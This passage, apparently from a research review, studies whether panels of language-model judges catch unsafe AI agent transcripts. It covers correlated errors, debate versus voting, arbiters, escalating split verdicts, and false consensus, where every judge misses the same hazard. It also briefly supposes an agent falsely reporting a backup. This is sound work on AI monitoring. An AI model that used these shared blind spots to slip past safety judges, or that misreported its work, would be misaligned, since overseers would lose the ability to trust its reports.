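Shu's study also shows that the effective number, as an average over all cases, can miss an improvement in the few that one vote decides. Replacing a randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests left the number practically unchanged but raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. This check had an unfair advantage, because its tests came from the same suite that supplied the reference labels. The whole gain came from four-to-three votes, where a single vote can change the outcome. These made up 16% of cases, and accuracy on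 them rose by 11.2 points.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample to the sceptics' pessimism, because its panel beat every one of its members despite having few effective votes. The judges checked whether product descriptions supported a stated attribute, such as a laptop stand's colour. Seven models with three prompts each made 21 judges. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right on 95.2% of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for its best member.

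Mixing models also helped. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between two prompts for the same model, compared with 0.34 between two different models. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%, while one model with three prompts reached 89.9%.

The reference labels favoured the panel, however. The researchers generated each product description to fit a chosen label, and they accepted that label without human review if the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of the products. On those products, the panel was automatically scored as right and any member that disagreed with it as wrong. An audit of 400 such cases suggests that this concealed panel errors on about 2% of all products. To match the panel, the best member would have to be right on between half and three quarters of the products with concealed errors. That seems unlikely but possible, so the panel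 probably did beat its members, though by less than the reported three points.

Together with Kohli's results, this shows that the effective number is not enough to predict whether a panel will beat its best judge, because the outcome also depends on how far that judge is ahead of the others.

### Removing a shared bias without reference labels

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate an answer's quality from other things that sway many judges at once, such as length. Their method analyses how the judges' scores rise and fall together. It first separates links between particular judges from hidden factors that affect many of them. It then treats the strongest factor as quality and the rest as bias, and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow the quality factor.

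The method usually beat other ways of combining scores in tests on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. It labelled toxic comments with 77.8% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for a majority vote. On a dataset of numerical ratings, it reduced error by about 9% compared with plain averaging. The headline figure of 26.8% comes from comparing it with majority voting on the same dataset, which suits such ratings less well than averaging does.

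The method has two versions, and neither was reliably better. On one preference dataset, one version scored 54.3%, a majority vote 62.6%, and the other version 69.5%. On picking the safer of two replies, the better version reached 73.1%, slightly below an older method called MACE. The main results do not include the best single judge, so they don't show whether the corrected panel would have beaten it.

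Any such method can detect from the scores that some judges reward length more than others, but it cannot detect an omission that every judge makes, such as overlooking the stopped medication in the psychosis transcript. If a shared bias is stronger than the judges' sense of quality, the method may also mislabel one as the other. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to check which factor is which.

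### Evidence from safety labels

The closest thing to a safety measurement comes from Li and colleagues, who had a slightly different panel of 32 judges label 1,000 online comments as toxic or not. Each comment had been rated by at least 50 people. The panel was worth only 1.68 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.58 and a ceiling of 1.7 votes, however many similar judges are added. The researchers chose comments spread evenly from those that few people found toxic to those that most people did, so the set contains more borderline cases than a typical stream of comments. Judging whether a comment is toxic is also a very different task from judging whether an agent's plan is dangerous.

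Other studies have compared safety judges with one another but not with reference labels. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, the kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.03 to 0.67. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that how much judges disagreed also depended on the safety criterion.

These results are somewhat encouraging for supporters of panels. When two judges disagree about a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is wrong, so frequent disagreement means they make many mistakes they do not share. The rate of disagreement does not show how many mistakes they do share, because two judges also agree when both are wrong.

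### A test that would settle the point

Finding out whether the judges make the same mistakes in a particular kind of risk assessment would take several hundred cases from that assessment, labelled by experts who have not seen the models' verdicts or from known outcomes. Kohli's estimate of the effective number became stable at 200 to 300 items. A safety test would need roughly that many unsafe cases, as well as safe ones, because it should measure correlation in misses and in false alarms separately.

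The invented set of 100 transcripts from the start of this report shows why. In its second version, judge A flagged five of the 20 unsafe transcripts, judge B flagged four different ones, and neither raised a false alarm. Over all 100 transcripts, their errors have a correlation of 0.66, which makes the judges look largely redundant. Most of that correlation comes from the 80 safe transcripts, which both judges got right. Among the 20 unsafe transcripts, the correlation is −0.29, because each judge caught cases that the other missed.

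The evaluator would then use half of the cases to choose the best single judge and set the panel's decision rule, and use the other half to compare the panel with that judge. The comparison has to be made at the same false-alarm rate, because a panel can always catch more unsafe cases by flagging more cases overall. If the panel missed clearly fewer unsafe cases than the chosen judge, supporters would be right about that kind of assessment.

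## Whether critique and arbitration correct errors or spread them

A panel benefits when its judges make different mistakes, but it can lose that benefit once they read one another's findings. In the invented psychosis case, judge A's critique might lead the others to treat the stopped medication as important, or their critiques might lead A to drop the panel's only correct finding.

### Counting the changes

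A critique round affects accuracy only through the verdicts that change:

accuracy after = accuracy before + share changed from wrong to right − share changed from right to wrong

Suppose three judges label 100 transcripts, read one another's reasons and then agree on every case:

| Judges right before critique | Transcripts | All three right afterwards | All three wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
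| 3 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 25 |

Before the critique, the judges are unanimous on 65 of the 100 transcripts, and the majority is right on 80. Afterwards they are unanimous on all 100 but right on only 75, because the critique has corrected three wrong verdicts and changed eight correct ones to wrong. Someone who looked only at the agreement would wrongly conclude that the critique had made the verdicts more accurate.

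The more accurate a panel already is, the more right verdicts critique can overturn and the fewer wrong ones it can correct. Suppose a panel is right with probability p, and critique corrects a share c of its wrong verdicts and overturns a share s of its right ones. Accuracy then rises only if (1 − p)c is larger than ps. A panel that is right 60% of the time benefits if c is more than 1.5 times s, while one that is right 90% of the time benefits only if c is more than nine times s.

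To check this, an evaluator needs reference labels only for the verdicts that changed. If critique changes 60 verdicts out of 1,000, and experts find that 35 changes were corrections and 25 were new errors, the panel gains ten correct verdicts, or one percentage point of accuracy. That would still be weak evidence that critique helps, because 60 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. For safety work, the evaluator should also count misses and false alarms separately. A round that removes ten false alarms and adds five misses raises accuracy but may make the panel more dangerous to rely on.

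### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of a debate's benefit comes from the debating. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic to medicine. The researchers either took a majority vote on the first answers or let the copies debate for two, three or five rounds before voting. They tested three debate designs. In the first, each copy read the answers of all the others, and in the second, it read only some of them. In the third, a central model combined the answers in every round.

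| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best debate without a central model | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Best debate with a central model | 66.7% | 60.9% |

Voting scored higher than debate on average and needed fewer model calls. For Qwen, the whole lead comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the debate method with the best average scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting scored 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting still leads by about two points without arithmetic. On the benchmark closest to a judge's work, choosing the better of two replies, every method scored between 44% and 54%, so it doesn't help decide between voting and debate.

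Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of debate that works like an urn. Each copy has an urn of ten balls, six for the right answer and four for wrong ones. One round then goes as follows:

1. Each copy draws a ball at random, gives the answer on it and puts it back. It is right with a probability of 60%.
2. Each copy reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one matching ball to its urn for each.
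3. The copies are equally accurate, so on average three of the five new balls are right.
4. On average, each urn now holds nine right balls out of 15, which is 60% again.

The share can change a lot in any one debate. Five right answers would raise it to 11 out of 15 (73%), and a single right answer would lower it to 7 out of 15 (47%). But the expected share stays at 60% however many rounds follow. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *martingale*.

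The final vote can even become slightly less accurate. If each of five independent copies is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. After one round in the urn model, the majority is right 67.5% of the time, because all five urns have received the same new balls and the copies are more likely to be wrong together.

The proof rests on two assumptions. The first is that a copy's peers are, on average, as accurate as it is. This is true of identical copies that all read one another, but not of every mixed panel, though Choi and colleagues derive a similar result for the pooled beliefs of a mixed panel. The second is that the models count answers and ignore reasons, so a good argument counts the same as a bad one. Supporters of critique believe that models do weigh reasons, and the proof can't refute this because it assumes they don't. It does show that debate among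 equally accurate models has no expected benefit if they only count answers.

In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual copies stayed mostly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. Exceptions included formal logic, where it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. Qwen's arithmetic also got much worse than vote counting would explain. The accuracy of its vote fell from 99% before the debate to 67% after three rounds, below the 81% that one copy scored alone.

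The researchers also tried locking in every right answer as soon as a copy gave it. With five rounds, this raised Qwen's average from about 71% to 83%. A real panel cannot do this without knowing the answers, and the method also preserves lucky guesses. Still, the size of the gain suggests that copies abandon many right answers during debate. Two practical substitutes, which favoured the majority's answer, reached about 76% at best, just short of the plain vote.

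### Right answers that did not survive discussion

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested panels that combined models of different ability. The researchers formed all ten possible panels of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each panel's majority vote before and after two rounds of discussion on three tasks. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of panel and task. It fell for all ten panels on common-sense questions but rose for six of the ten on school mathematics.

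The worst result came from a panel of one Llama and two Mistrals, whose score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 40% to 28%. The panel with one of each model gained 5.6 points on the same test. Many of the other differences are only a point or two, no larger than their standard errors.

More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other panel member shared it, as was the case for judge A. Telling the models that they would earn a payoff for correct answers did not reduce these changes, and in many cases they became more common.

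These models are old and small, and newer ones may change their answers less often. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), panels that included GPT-5.6 models discussed 50 opinion questions. Members ended with the option they had started with in 92 to 97% of comparisons. But the agreement they reported varied with the tone they were told to use. Under friendly instructions, 71 to 96% of replies reported strong agreement, compared with 10 to 19% under hostile ones. Opinion questions have no right answer, so the study can't show whether members should have changed their choices. It does suggest that a heated debate is poor evidence that anyone reconsidered.

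### When judges debate

Most of these experiments concern models that answer questions rather than judge answers. *Judging with Many Minds* tested judges by making changes that should not affect a verdict. The researchers swapped the order of two answers, padded one of them, claimed that most people preferred one, or asked the judge to reason before comparing them. They measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

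Judges became less consistent after the first exchange with a critic in all nine pairings of judge and critic, on both datasets and all four tests. For instance, when DeepSeek-V3 filled both roles, its consistency on MT-Bench when the order of the answers was swapped fell from 82% to 72%, and two more rounds did not restore it.

The researchers describe this drop in consistency as amplified bias, but it may partly be noise. A judge that often changes its verdict under criticism will be less consistent even if it has no bias. Repeating each debate with an unchanged prompt would show how much of the drop is random. These figures also measure consistency rather than accuracy, so they can't be used directly to count right and wrong changes.

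*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured how accurately small models judged whether solutions to problems were correct when given the reference answer. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time. A majority vote of three improved on the best judge by only 0.06 percentage points, and every debating panel scored 0.69 to 3.29 points below its strongest member. When judges are this accurate, critique has far more chances to overturn a correct verdict than to fix a wrong one.

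The strongest evidence for having judges debate comes from Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. Seven copies of a model judged each case and debated for up to ten rounds, stopping early if they all agreed. Compared with a vote among seven copies that did not debate, debate was more accurate in 15 of 22 combinations of model and dataset, less accurate in six and equal in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all six datasets. Its largest gain was from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which of two answers follows the instructions.

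However, only five of the 22 differences are larger than the reported margins of error, and three of those five are losses, including a 7.8-point drop for Llama on a reasoning benchmark. The debates also used far more computing power than the votes.

Hu and colleagues prove that debate beats the initial majority vote, which seems to contradict Choi and colleagues. The two proofs make different assumptions about what a judge can learn from its peers. Hu and colleagues assume that each response carries evidence about the right way to understand the task, that the judges weigh this evidence correctly, and that at least one judge starts from the right understanding. Their result is unsurprising under these assumptions, but it depends on the judges recognising a good argument. The proof also assumes that responses are independent once the judges share an understanding of the task, which is doubtful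 after they have read one another's responses.

On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, debate usually brought all seven judges on a panel to the same answer, whether it was right or wrong, mostly within two rounds.

The "stability detection" in the paper's title is a rule for ending debates early. After each round, Hu and colleagues fit a curve to the number of judges who were right on each case. They stop when the curve has hardly changed for two consecutive rounds, with the largest gap between its old and new cumulative versions below 0.05. The rule ended debates after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than with all ten. Counting the judges who were right requires reference labels, so an evaluator could use the rule on labelled cases to choose a number of rounds, but not to decide when to stop the debate over a new, unlabelled transcript.

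### Debate and voting at equal compute

Three models that debate for three rounds produce nine answers, so the fair comparison is a vote over nine independent answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) made that comparison with 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of the four tasks, but it had no advantage over the nine-answer vote. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange.

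Reading each other's arguments also uses computing power that models could spend on reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared voting and debate with equal token budgets in 980 settings. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was largest with small budgets and almost disappeared with large ones.

Models can do better when they revise their answers alone than when they debate them. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared copies of a model that reviewed their own answers in isolation with copies that debated. On hard multiple-choice questions, isolated review scored 2.7 to 6.0 points higher than debate for all three models tested and used less than half as many tokens.

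Some results favor debate. *PACE* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on 1,000 difficult questions and found that debate beat voting by 1.3 points at comparable compute. A method in which models merge one another's answers in stages beat voting by 2.7 points. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found debate slightly ahead on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. These studies use questions with known answers, not safety verdicts, but they suggest a reasonable default, which is that anyone who adds a critique round to a panel should have to show that it beats spending the same money on more votes.

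### What could reconcile the results

Debate sometimes helps, most plausibly because it brings in new evidence. Judges with the same transcript and similar training can tell each other only what they noticed, whereas a judge with another source can add a fact. The debaters in *Tool-MAD* (2026), a fact-checking system, use different search tools and can look for more evidence in later rounds. In one example, the first round found too little evidence to judge a claim about the first ascent of a mountain, and later searches supported the claim. In earlier research that Qian reviews, debate helped judges when the debaters could see an article that the judges couldn't, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information. A safety panel could apply this by giving one judge the agent's full logs and another the results of a code test.

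Differences between panel members may also matter. In the forecasting experiments described earlier, discussion helped mixed groups but not groups made up of copies of one model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied panels of judges who had read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about an obscure scientific topic. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one, even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. In diverse panels, minority judges gave up a wrong answer more often.

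None of the voting or deliberation methods significantly improved the accuracy of model panels with three to seven members, despite the panels' diversity. Human groups improved from 45.8% accuracy before the debate to 65.3% with weighted voting. The human judges had much more room to improve than some of the models, since GPT-5.2 was already right 85% of the time before reading a debate.

The effect of distinct roles is harder to assess, because RADAR introduced them along with new instructions and an arbiter, and its gain could come from any of these. There is better evidence that the quality of the critic matters. *Judging with Many Minds* also used a critic modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency on MT-Bench when the order of the answers was swapped was 83% after three rounds, compared with 79% without a debate and 65%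 when GPT-4o-mini was its own critic. This improvement applies to one bias that engineers already knew how to remove, and nobody has a comparable method for a critic that misunderstands what makes a reply dangerous.

Hiding who wrote each finding does not stop a judge from deferring to a majority. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, the prompt attributed the other answers only to "other agents", and models still abandoned right answers.

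Models may adopt a peer's wrong answer even without a bad argument to persuade them. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) made models answer immediately after reading a peer's message, before they could write any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the answers that changed during a debate had already changed by then, compared with 22% when the model reconsidered alone. Much of the written reasoning may therefore justify a switch that has already happened. Showing judges the objections without the labels or the vote count might help, because they would have no answer to copy.

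Models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to their peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) therefore includes a control in which a model answers the same question again without seeing any other answers. Without such a control, researchers may attribute changes to the critique that would have happened anyway.

### Does an arbiter beat a vote?

The baseline for an arbiter that reads the judges' final opinions is a majority vote over those opinions, which needs no extra model calls. As in the earlier accounting, the arbiter gains a point for each wrong majority it overrules and loses one for each right majority it overrules. Experts would need to label only the cases where the arbiter and the majority differ.

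Researchers have rarely measured this. For many arbiter systems, they compare the whole system with a single judge, which cannot show what the arbiter contributes. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) notes a related lack of controlled comparisons between arbiters that pick one of the candidate answers and arbiters that write a new one.

The closest thing to a direct test is in *Meta-Moderator* (2026). Copies of Llama-3.1-8B debated under the same rules for when to stop, and the researchers varied how the debate turned into an answer:

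| Final decision | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.4% | 24.1% | 29.4% | 66.2% | 62.4% |
| Ordinary model as arbiter | 80.4% | 27.7% | 33.6% | 66.8% | 62.2% |
| Specially trained arbiter | 83.8% | 27.7% | 35.8% | 72.0% | 67.2% |

The ordinary arbiter beat the vote by 1.8 points on average, mostly on competition mathematics, where a reader can check the steps of an argument. The trained arbiter's average lead was five points. Training an arbiter for risk assessment would probably require many cases with known answers.

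Choi and colleagues' central model did much worse than a vote, but it intervened in every round, so its errors could spread through the rest of the debate. An arbiter that acts only at the end cannot spread errors this way.

An arbiter can also bring back a single judge's weaknesses, such as order bias, because one model again makes the final decision. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that even MiniMax-M2.7, a strong judge, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of two answers.

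In *Judging with Many Minds*, arbiters that read independent judgements were about as consistent as single judges, typically within two percentage points. They were less affected by the order of the answers when they had more judgements to read. GPT-4o-mini's consistency under swapped order rose from 79% alone to 85% when it wrote its own verdict after reading four judgements. But when DeepSeek-V3 had to choose the best of four judgements, its resistance to a claim about what most people preferred fell from 69% to 64%. The arbiters also did not favour the judge that was immune to order. The study did not compare these arbiters with a vote over the same judgements, so the improvement on order might come from the panel rather than the arbitration.

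### Grant-review panels

Scientists who review grant applications have long used a similar procedure: they score each proposal alone, discuss it and score it again. In mock review panels that Pier and colleagues ran in 2017, discussion brought the scores within each panel closer together, but the scores of separate panels did not converge. An applicant's result could therefore depend on which panel read the proposal, even though the members of each panel nearly agreed.

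*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a European funding programme, cites other research in which discussion among reviewers reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. In the programme itself, reviewers agreed closely both before and after they met, perhaps because many of the proposals were good. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites some studies that estimate discussion changes the funding decision for only 10 to 13% of proposals.

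The Delphi panels of language models showed a similar pattern. Developers could test for this by giving the same transcripts to two panels that never see each other's findings. If each panel becomes unanimous but the two panels still disagree, the discussion has produced agreement without making the assessment more reliable.

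## What unanimous and split verdicts say about a single case

Discussion can make a panel unanimous without making it right, so an evaluator looking for doubtful cases should look at the votes the judges cast before discussion. On one view, those votes are a panel's most useful output. The evaluator accepts the cases on which the judges agree and sends the rest to human reviewers, who can then spend their time where errors are most likely. *AURA-Eval*, for instance, treats unanimity as the best sign that a single label is reliable. This plan works if split verdicts contain most of the errors and unanimous verdicts contain very few.

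### What logic alone can show

If two judges give a case different labels, at least one must be wrong, but matching labels don't show that either is right. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this asymmetry to build an alarm that needs no reference labels. For each possible number of unsafe cases, the method calculates the best each judge could have done, given how many cases it flagged. The alarm goes off if, for every one of those numbers, at least one judge's best possible performance is below a chosen standard.

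Suppose judge A flags 10 of 100 transcripts and judge B flags 40. The evaluator requires each judge to be right on at least 90% of the unsafe transcripts and 90% of the safe ones.

- If 11 or fewer transcripts are unsafe, at least 29 of B's flags are false alarms, and B is right on at most about two thirds of the safe transcripts.
- If 12 or more are unsafe, A's ten flags can cover at most ten of them, or 83%.

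One of the judges therefore fails the standard whatever the truth is, though the counts do not show which one. In a companion paper, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel points out that such an alarm is never false, but it can easily miss a failing judge. If both judges had flagged the same ten transcripts, no alarm would go off even if all ten flags were wrong, because the counts would be consistent with both judges being perfect.

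The alarm can also understate a problem. Corrada-Emmanuel tried it on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench that both GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators had graded. The counts were enough to prove only that at least one grader was right at most about 46% of the time on one kind of label. But according to the human labels, GPT-4 recognised only about 14% of the ties.

Agreement among judges can be evidence that a verdict is correct, though not proof, because independent judges would rarely all miss the same unsafe case. But real judges share many of their errors, so only measurement can show how strong that evidence is.

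### How often unanimous panels are right

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* includes accuracy at each level of agreement for the 1,000 MNLI items, in which the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another:

| Vote | Items | Panel right | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | 29 |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 38 |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 49 |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 51 |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 62 |
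| Judges used all three labels | 111 | 54% | 51 |

The panel was wrong on 9% of items when its verdict was unanimous and on 21% when one judge dissented. Across all items with dissent, it was wrong on 36.9%. The vote split therefore helps predict whether a verdict is right, but unanimity is much weaker evidence than it would be if the judges erred independently. In that case, about 0.02% of the 319 unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, which is less than one verdict, whereas 29 were actually wrong.

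When there are more than two labels, judges can disagree and still all be wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. They were unanimous on 29 of these and divided between two wrong labels on the other 22. A split between wrong labels cannot happen with a yes-or-no safety label.

*AURA-Eval* provides figures for safety labels. It places an AI agent in a risky situation, such as a request to shut down a computer while a video editor with unsaved work is open. Judges then label how clearly the agent's reasoning recognises the risk, what type of action the agent takes, and whether the action is safe. In a check against human labels, five judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google assessed 243 samples, each for one of the three labels:

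| Label | Right when unanimous | Right with a divided majority | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the risk | 18 of 19 | 27 of 47 | 16 |
| Type of action | 29 of 29 | 33 of 47 | 1 |
| Safe or unsafe | 37 of 38 | 29 of 46 | 0 |
| Total | 84 of 86 | 89 of 140 | 17 |

The panel's verdict matched the reference label in 98% of the unanimous cases and 64% of those with a divided majority. The panel probably had little influence on the reference labels, because three people labelled each sample independently without seeing the judges' labels. Reviewers then settled the unresolved cases. The researchers do not state whether these reviewers knew the panel's verdict, but the reviewers had few cases to decide, since at least two of the three annotators agreed on all but 11 samples.

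The panel influenced which cases people checked, because the researchers deliberately sampled unanimous, divided and tied cases. The table therefore can't show how often the panel splits in practice. The researchers also dropped eight samples because the situation was ambiguous or more than one label was defensible.

A more important reason for caution is that the judges' instructions for the safety label explained the risk in the scenario. The judges had to decide whether the agent had avoided a known hazard, which is easier than finding the hazard themselves. If no judge notices a hazard, they will all label unsafe behavior as safe. The sample is also small, so one error in 38 unanimous safety labels is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

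Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge on the 17 ties, with 11 right (64.7%). That is a weak reason to make it the arbiter, because this was the highest of five scores on very few cases, and 16 of the 17 concern the recognition of risk, the label on which people also agreed least. On the 140 cases with a divided majority, Gemini was right 60.7% of the time, slightly less often than the majority. Giving those cases to Gemini, the panel's strongest member, would not have helped, so escalated cases need a reviewer with better judgement or more information.

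The researchers reduced the panel to three judges for the benchmark, partly because the smaller panel was unanimous on 122 samples instead of 86. The 122 include the original 86, and on the other 36 at least one of the removed judges had dissented. Removing a dissenter creates unanimity without adding evidence, so the 98% figure does not apply to the smaller panel. The researchers also did not choose a different trio that was unanimous on fewer samples (108) but more accurate overall (78.4% compared with 74.7%).

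### When every judge accepts the same false claim

Sending only split verdicts to a human reviewer cannot catch an error that all the judges share. In the first version of the invented set of 100 transcripts, the reviewer would have received only the one transcript on which judges A and B disagreed, and the 15 misses that A and B shared would have remained.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measured this kind of *false consensus* among three small models that judged factual claims without looking anything up. The researchers altered a number in some true claims and a name in others. All three judges accepted 15.9% of the claims with altered numbers, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. All three accepted only 3.1% of the claims with altered names, but that was 18 times the expected rate. Both percentages exclude claims that GPT-4o also failed to recognise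 as false, so the difficulty of the claims is unlikely to fully explain the shared errors.

Zhou and Lin's remedy is to escalate acceptances instead of splits:

1. The evaluator tests the panel on labelled claims and measures how often the judges miss the same false ones.
2. If their misses overlap too much, every new claim that the majority accepts goes back to the same judges, this time with a trusted source.
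3. A claim that the majority rejects stays rejected.

The table compares this policy with others on claims with altered numbers. Each test used 150 true and 150 altered claims, and the figures are averages over ten tests:

| Policy | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Extra judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no checks | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Check splits against a source | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
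| Check acceptances against a source | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check everything against a source | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking the split verdicts caught none of the false claims that the three judges had accepted unanimously. Checking the accepted claims removed all of them and took only slightly more model calls, but it left many true claims rejected. That tradeoff suits a safety gate, where accepting a case means calling it safe.

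The zeros come from favourable conditions, in which each source directly contradicted the altered claim. With scientific claims and a crude search tool, checking acceptances cut the share of false claims accepted from 21.1% to about 2%, but it also cut the share of true claims accepted from 59.5% to about 30%. A panel of larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, still unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims.

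A source can even distract judges from errors that it does not address. When Zhou and Lin tested claims that contradicted themselves, the panel accepted 1.3% of them without sources but 13.8% when it judged every claim against a source. Rechecking only the claims the panel accepted avoids this danger, because a recheck then cannot reverse a rejection.

Safety panels could also check parts of a transcript against a source, though no source can show whether the whole transcript is safe. For example, if all the judges pass an agent's work because the agent reported making a backup, the evaluator can look for the backup in the logs.

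### When one judge is always more lenient

Judges sometimes disagree because some are consistently stricter than others. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* attributes the disagreement among its three judges to this rather than to random noise. In such panels, a split mainly shows that a case falls between the judges' standards, and the same judge usually gives the more lenient verdict.

Keeman and Keeman (2026) argue in *aipsy-judge* that averaging scores is unsafe when judges disagree. Three models scored 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companion and coaching conversations on a scale from 0 to 5. Among messages that required the chatbot to handle a crisis, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 30.8% as failures, GPT-5.4 mini 26.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.7%. In one conversation the user was holding blades, and the chatbot responded warmly but did not offer emergency resources or involve a parent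 who was present. Gemini gave the reply full marks for crisis handling. The three scores averaged above 3, so with a failure threshold of 2.5, the average would not have flagged the reply.

Suppose the scores for such a reply are 2, 2 and 5. The average is 3, so the reply passes even though two of the three judges failed it. The average also hides the disagreement that should have sent the case to a human. The median is 2, which would fail the reply, as would a majority vote. The problem in this example comes from averaging, so a panel can avoid it by using another decision rule.

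The averaged scores also agreed with a human expert more closely than this argument suggests. A psychologist rated 173 of the messages. Gemini's scores for crisis handling were 1.89 points higher than the psychologist's, but that figure comes from only about 11 messages. On whether the chatbot kept appropriate boundaries, which applied to about 109 messages, Gemini was too lenient and the other two judges were too strict. Their errors largely cancelled, so the average was 0.10 points too low, closer to the psychologist's ratings than any single judge was. Those ratings are an uncertain standard because they come from one person, who works for Keeman and Keeman's lab and helped design the scoring system. The lab also released its own judge as an alternative to the three models.

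The judges agreed much better on whether a message contained any sign of crisis at all, splitting on 204 of the 3,000 messages (6.8%). Keeman and Keeman consider this crisis flag ready for use because its errors are mostly false alarms. But the psychologist flagged 12 of the 173 messages, and the pooled verdict missed three of them. Twelve cases are too few for a firm estimate, but missing a quarter of them is a poor result for the label the judges agreed on best.

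### How disagreement varies with harm and language

The number of splits depends on what the judges are assessing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated chatbot answers into five languages and had six judges label every version. On overt harms such as violence, Krippendorff's alpha for the safety labels was about 0.6 in English, French and Arabic, 0.56 in Farsi, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. Raw agreement stayed at about 90% in all six languages. The judges agreed more consistently on whether the chatbot had refused to answer, with an alpha of about 0.9 in every language.

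On regulated advice and automated decisions, the near-zero alpha for safety in English recurred in the other five languages, although the judges matched on 74 to 79% of the answers. (The published figures for French and Farsi are identical on all six criteria in this group, which is probably a copying error.)

Escalating every split would send reviewers a larger share of the answers about credit scores or visas than of the answers about violence. Much of that work could be unnecessary, because some of the splits come from Claude Haiku's broader definition of unsafe advice. Judges that apply different definitions can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Clarifying the definition once could settle more of these cases than reviewing them one at a time.

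Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations and found that it was better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing missing content. For example, it labelled the Hindi version of one answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe, although that had no warnings either. If other judges share this weakness, they will tend to unanimously pass replies that are dangerous because of what they leave out, such as any mention of the stopped medication in the psychosis case.

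### Escalating splits among 1,000 cases

The results from the nine-judge panel show what escalation could achieve. The majority was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 MNLI items. The table assumes that human reviewers always give the reference label:

| When a case goes to review | Cases to review | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 280 |
| The vote is 5–4, or the judges use all three labels | 227 | 113 | 167 |
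| At least two judges dissent | 503 | 213 | 67 |
| Any judge dissents | 681 | 251 | 29 |

Escalating every split verdict catches 90% of the errors, but people have to review 681 cases, more than two thirds of the total. The votes still help them find errors, since 681 cases picked at random would contain only about 191 errors. Even a lone dissent is worth following up here. Reviewing the 178 cases with an 8–1 vote catches 38 errors, about one for every five reviews, compared with one for every 11 among unanimous verdicts.

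Reviewers also make mistakes. If they were wrong on 5% of the 681 cases, they would leave about 34 errors, more than the 29 among the unanimous verdicts.

If people review every split verdict, their workload differs greatly between panels. Keeman and Keeman's judges split on the crisis flag in 68 of every 1,000 messages. The three judges in *Safety Direction Adapter* split on 776 of every 1,000 responses, so escalating every split would have sent about 214,000 of the 275,966 judged responses to people. Judges that share blind spots also split rarely, so a light workload doesn't necessarily mean that the panel's verdicts are reliable.

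### What a guarantee covers

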